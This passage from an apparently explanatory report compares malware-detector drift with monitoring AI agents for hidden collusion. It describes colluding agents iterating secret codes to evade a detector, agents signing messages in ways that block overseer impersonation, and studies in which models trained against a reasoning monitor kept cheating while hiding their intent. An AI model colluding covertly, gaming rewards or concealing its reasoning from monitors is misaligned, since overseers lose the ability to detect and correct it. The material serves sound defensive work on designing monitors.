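F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. The detector in the first row of the table at the start of this section would score about 0.002, despite its recall of 90 per cent.

| Classifier | F1 with shuffled dates | F1 on later apps |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 |
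| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |

The share of malware in the test also greatly affected the score. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained MaMaDroid on apps from 2014, 90 per cent of them malware, it scored 0.96 on later apps if 90 per cent of those were malware too, but 0.30 if only 10 per cent were. Tests of collusion detectors in which half the cases involve collusion can mislead in the same way.

They also warn against taking the harmless examples from one period and the malicious ones from another, because a classifier may then learn to recognise the period, for example from functions that only newer apps use. Similarly, a classifier trained on colluding agents from last year's model and honest agents from this year's might learn to tell the models apart.

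Malware classifiers still gradually get worse as malware changes, a problem that *Trident* (2026) calls pervasive. The usual remedy is to have experts label new samples and to retrain regularly, which is effective but expensive. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the Android study, found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time. Newer methods reduce the cost. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes one that retrains on a mixture of typical and unusual older samples.

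A defender also has to notice when a detector is failing. The most common methods track its error rate, but *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out that these methods need correct labels immediately, and that labels for malware usually arrive late. An overseer looking for hidden coordination may never get them, but can instead measure how much new messages differ from those the detector was trained on. Honest agents also write differently after a change of model or task, though, so the difference alone would not show whether anyone was evading the detector.

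### An opponent that keeps changing its code

In August 2026, Ghanem proposed testing collusion detectors against an opponent that responds to them. The test would proceed in rounds:

1. A controller gives the colluding agents a code, which may use their wording, choice of facts, formatting, timing or tool calls.
2. The agents work through several tasks while the controller measures how much hidden information gets through and how suspicious the detector finds them.
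3. The controller tries variations of the code and keeps the least suspicious one that still gets enough information through.
4. The agents start again with the new code.

The controller knows how the detector works, but not which honest conversations the defender used to set its threshold. Ghanem would set that threshold so that at most 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent of honest cases exceeded it. In the million conversations above, even the stricter setting would allow up to 1,000 false alarms.

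The main result would be a curve showing the detector's AUROC after each round. Suppose it starts at 0.98 and falls to 0.90, 0.82 and 0.74 over three rounds, an average of 0.82 across those rounds. Since 0.74 is halfway between 0.98 and chance (0.5), what Ghanem calls the adaptation half-life is three rounds. A test against a single fixed code would have measured only the initial 0.98.

Ghanem has not yet published any measurements from this test. The paper labels every number in its results tables as an illustrative placeholder, to be replaced after the experiments, so these numbers are not evidence that the detector works or that adaptation defeats it.

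The paper's mathematical limit does not depend on those numbers. For any test that uses only what the monitor can observe,

recall ≤ *f* + √(*D*/2)

where *f* is the false-positive rate and *D* is the relative entropy, as in Cachin's formula. The colluding reviewer from the previous section produced about 0.001 nats per message, or 0.005 in a conversation of five messages. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, no test of such a conversation could have a recall above 6 per cent. If all ten guilty conversations in the million were like this, a detector would on average find fewer than one of them among its 10,000 false alarms.

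Combining conversations helps detection because evidence accumulates across them. Ghanem warns that colluding agents could spread a message over several sessions to exploit detectors that start afresh with each one. The proposed remedies are to link sessions by a stable identifier for each agent, or to use a test that carries weak evidence from one session to the next.

The proposed opponent is weaker than a real one in that it changes its code only through instructions, whereas training might produce subtler codes. It is stronger in that the controller gives every colluding agent the new code at once. Unlike a virus, which can change alone, real agents would have to agree on each new code, perhaps over a channel that the overseer is watching.

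### The pace of change

Virus writers took years to make each major advance. Eight years passed between the first polymorphic virus and the first metamorphic one, which gave antivirus companies time to build emulators. Virus writers could also test their viruses against antivirus software. *Trident* cites research showing that malware developers often submit early versions to public detection tools.

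Agents can adapt within a single incident. Baronchelli mentions that some agents on the July message board began signing their messages cryptographically after they encountered impostors. The signatures would also have made it harder for an overseer to pose as one of these agents.

Training can change every copy of a model at once, and it may teach concealment that no one intended. Suppose honest work earns an average of 0.4 points in training, a successful cheat earns 1, and the developers deduct 2 points whenever a monitor flags a cheat. The monitor flags 95 per cent of open cheats and 5 per cent of disguised ones. An open cheat then earns 1 − 0.95 × 2 = −0.9 points on average, and a disguised one earns 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.9. If the model ever tries a disguised cheat, training will favour disguised cheating over honest work.

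Vaid summarises two studies in which something like this happened. Baker and colleagues (2025) used a monitor that could detect cheating on programming tasks by reading a model's written reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and trained hard enough, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning. In 2026, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that models can learn to conceal their intentions in this way even when training penalises only their final actions, and that the concealment can carry over to new tasks.

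Both studies concern what a model writes while working, rather than messages between agents. But the hidden messages that Mathew and colleagues reported in 2024 also arose through training, so the same risk probably applies to monitors of agents' messages. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping at least one detector out of the training reward and using it only to check the finished model. If they keep retraining until that detector stops raising alarms, they will select for models that evade it.

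Each new version of a model may also write differently for innocent reasons, so the overseer has to measure the false-positive rate again. Confirming a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 innocent conversations. A company whose agents hold a million conversations a day would collect that many in about seven hours, but it would still need a way to establish that they were innocent.
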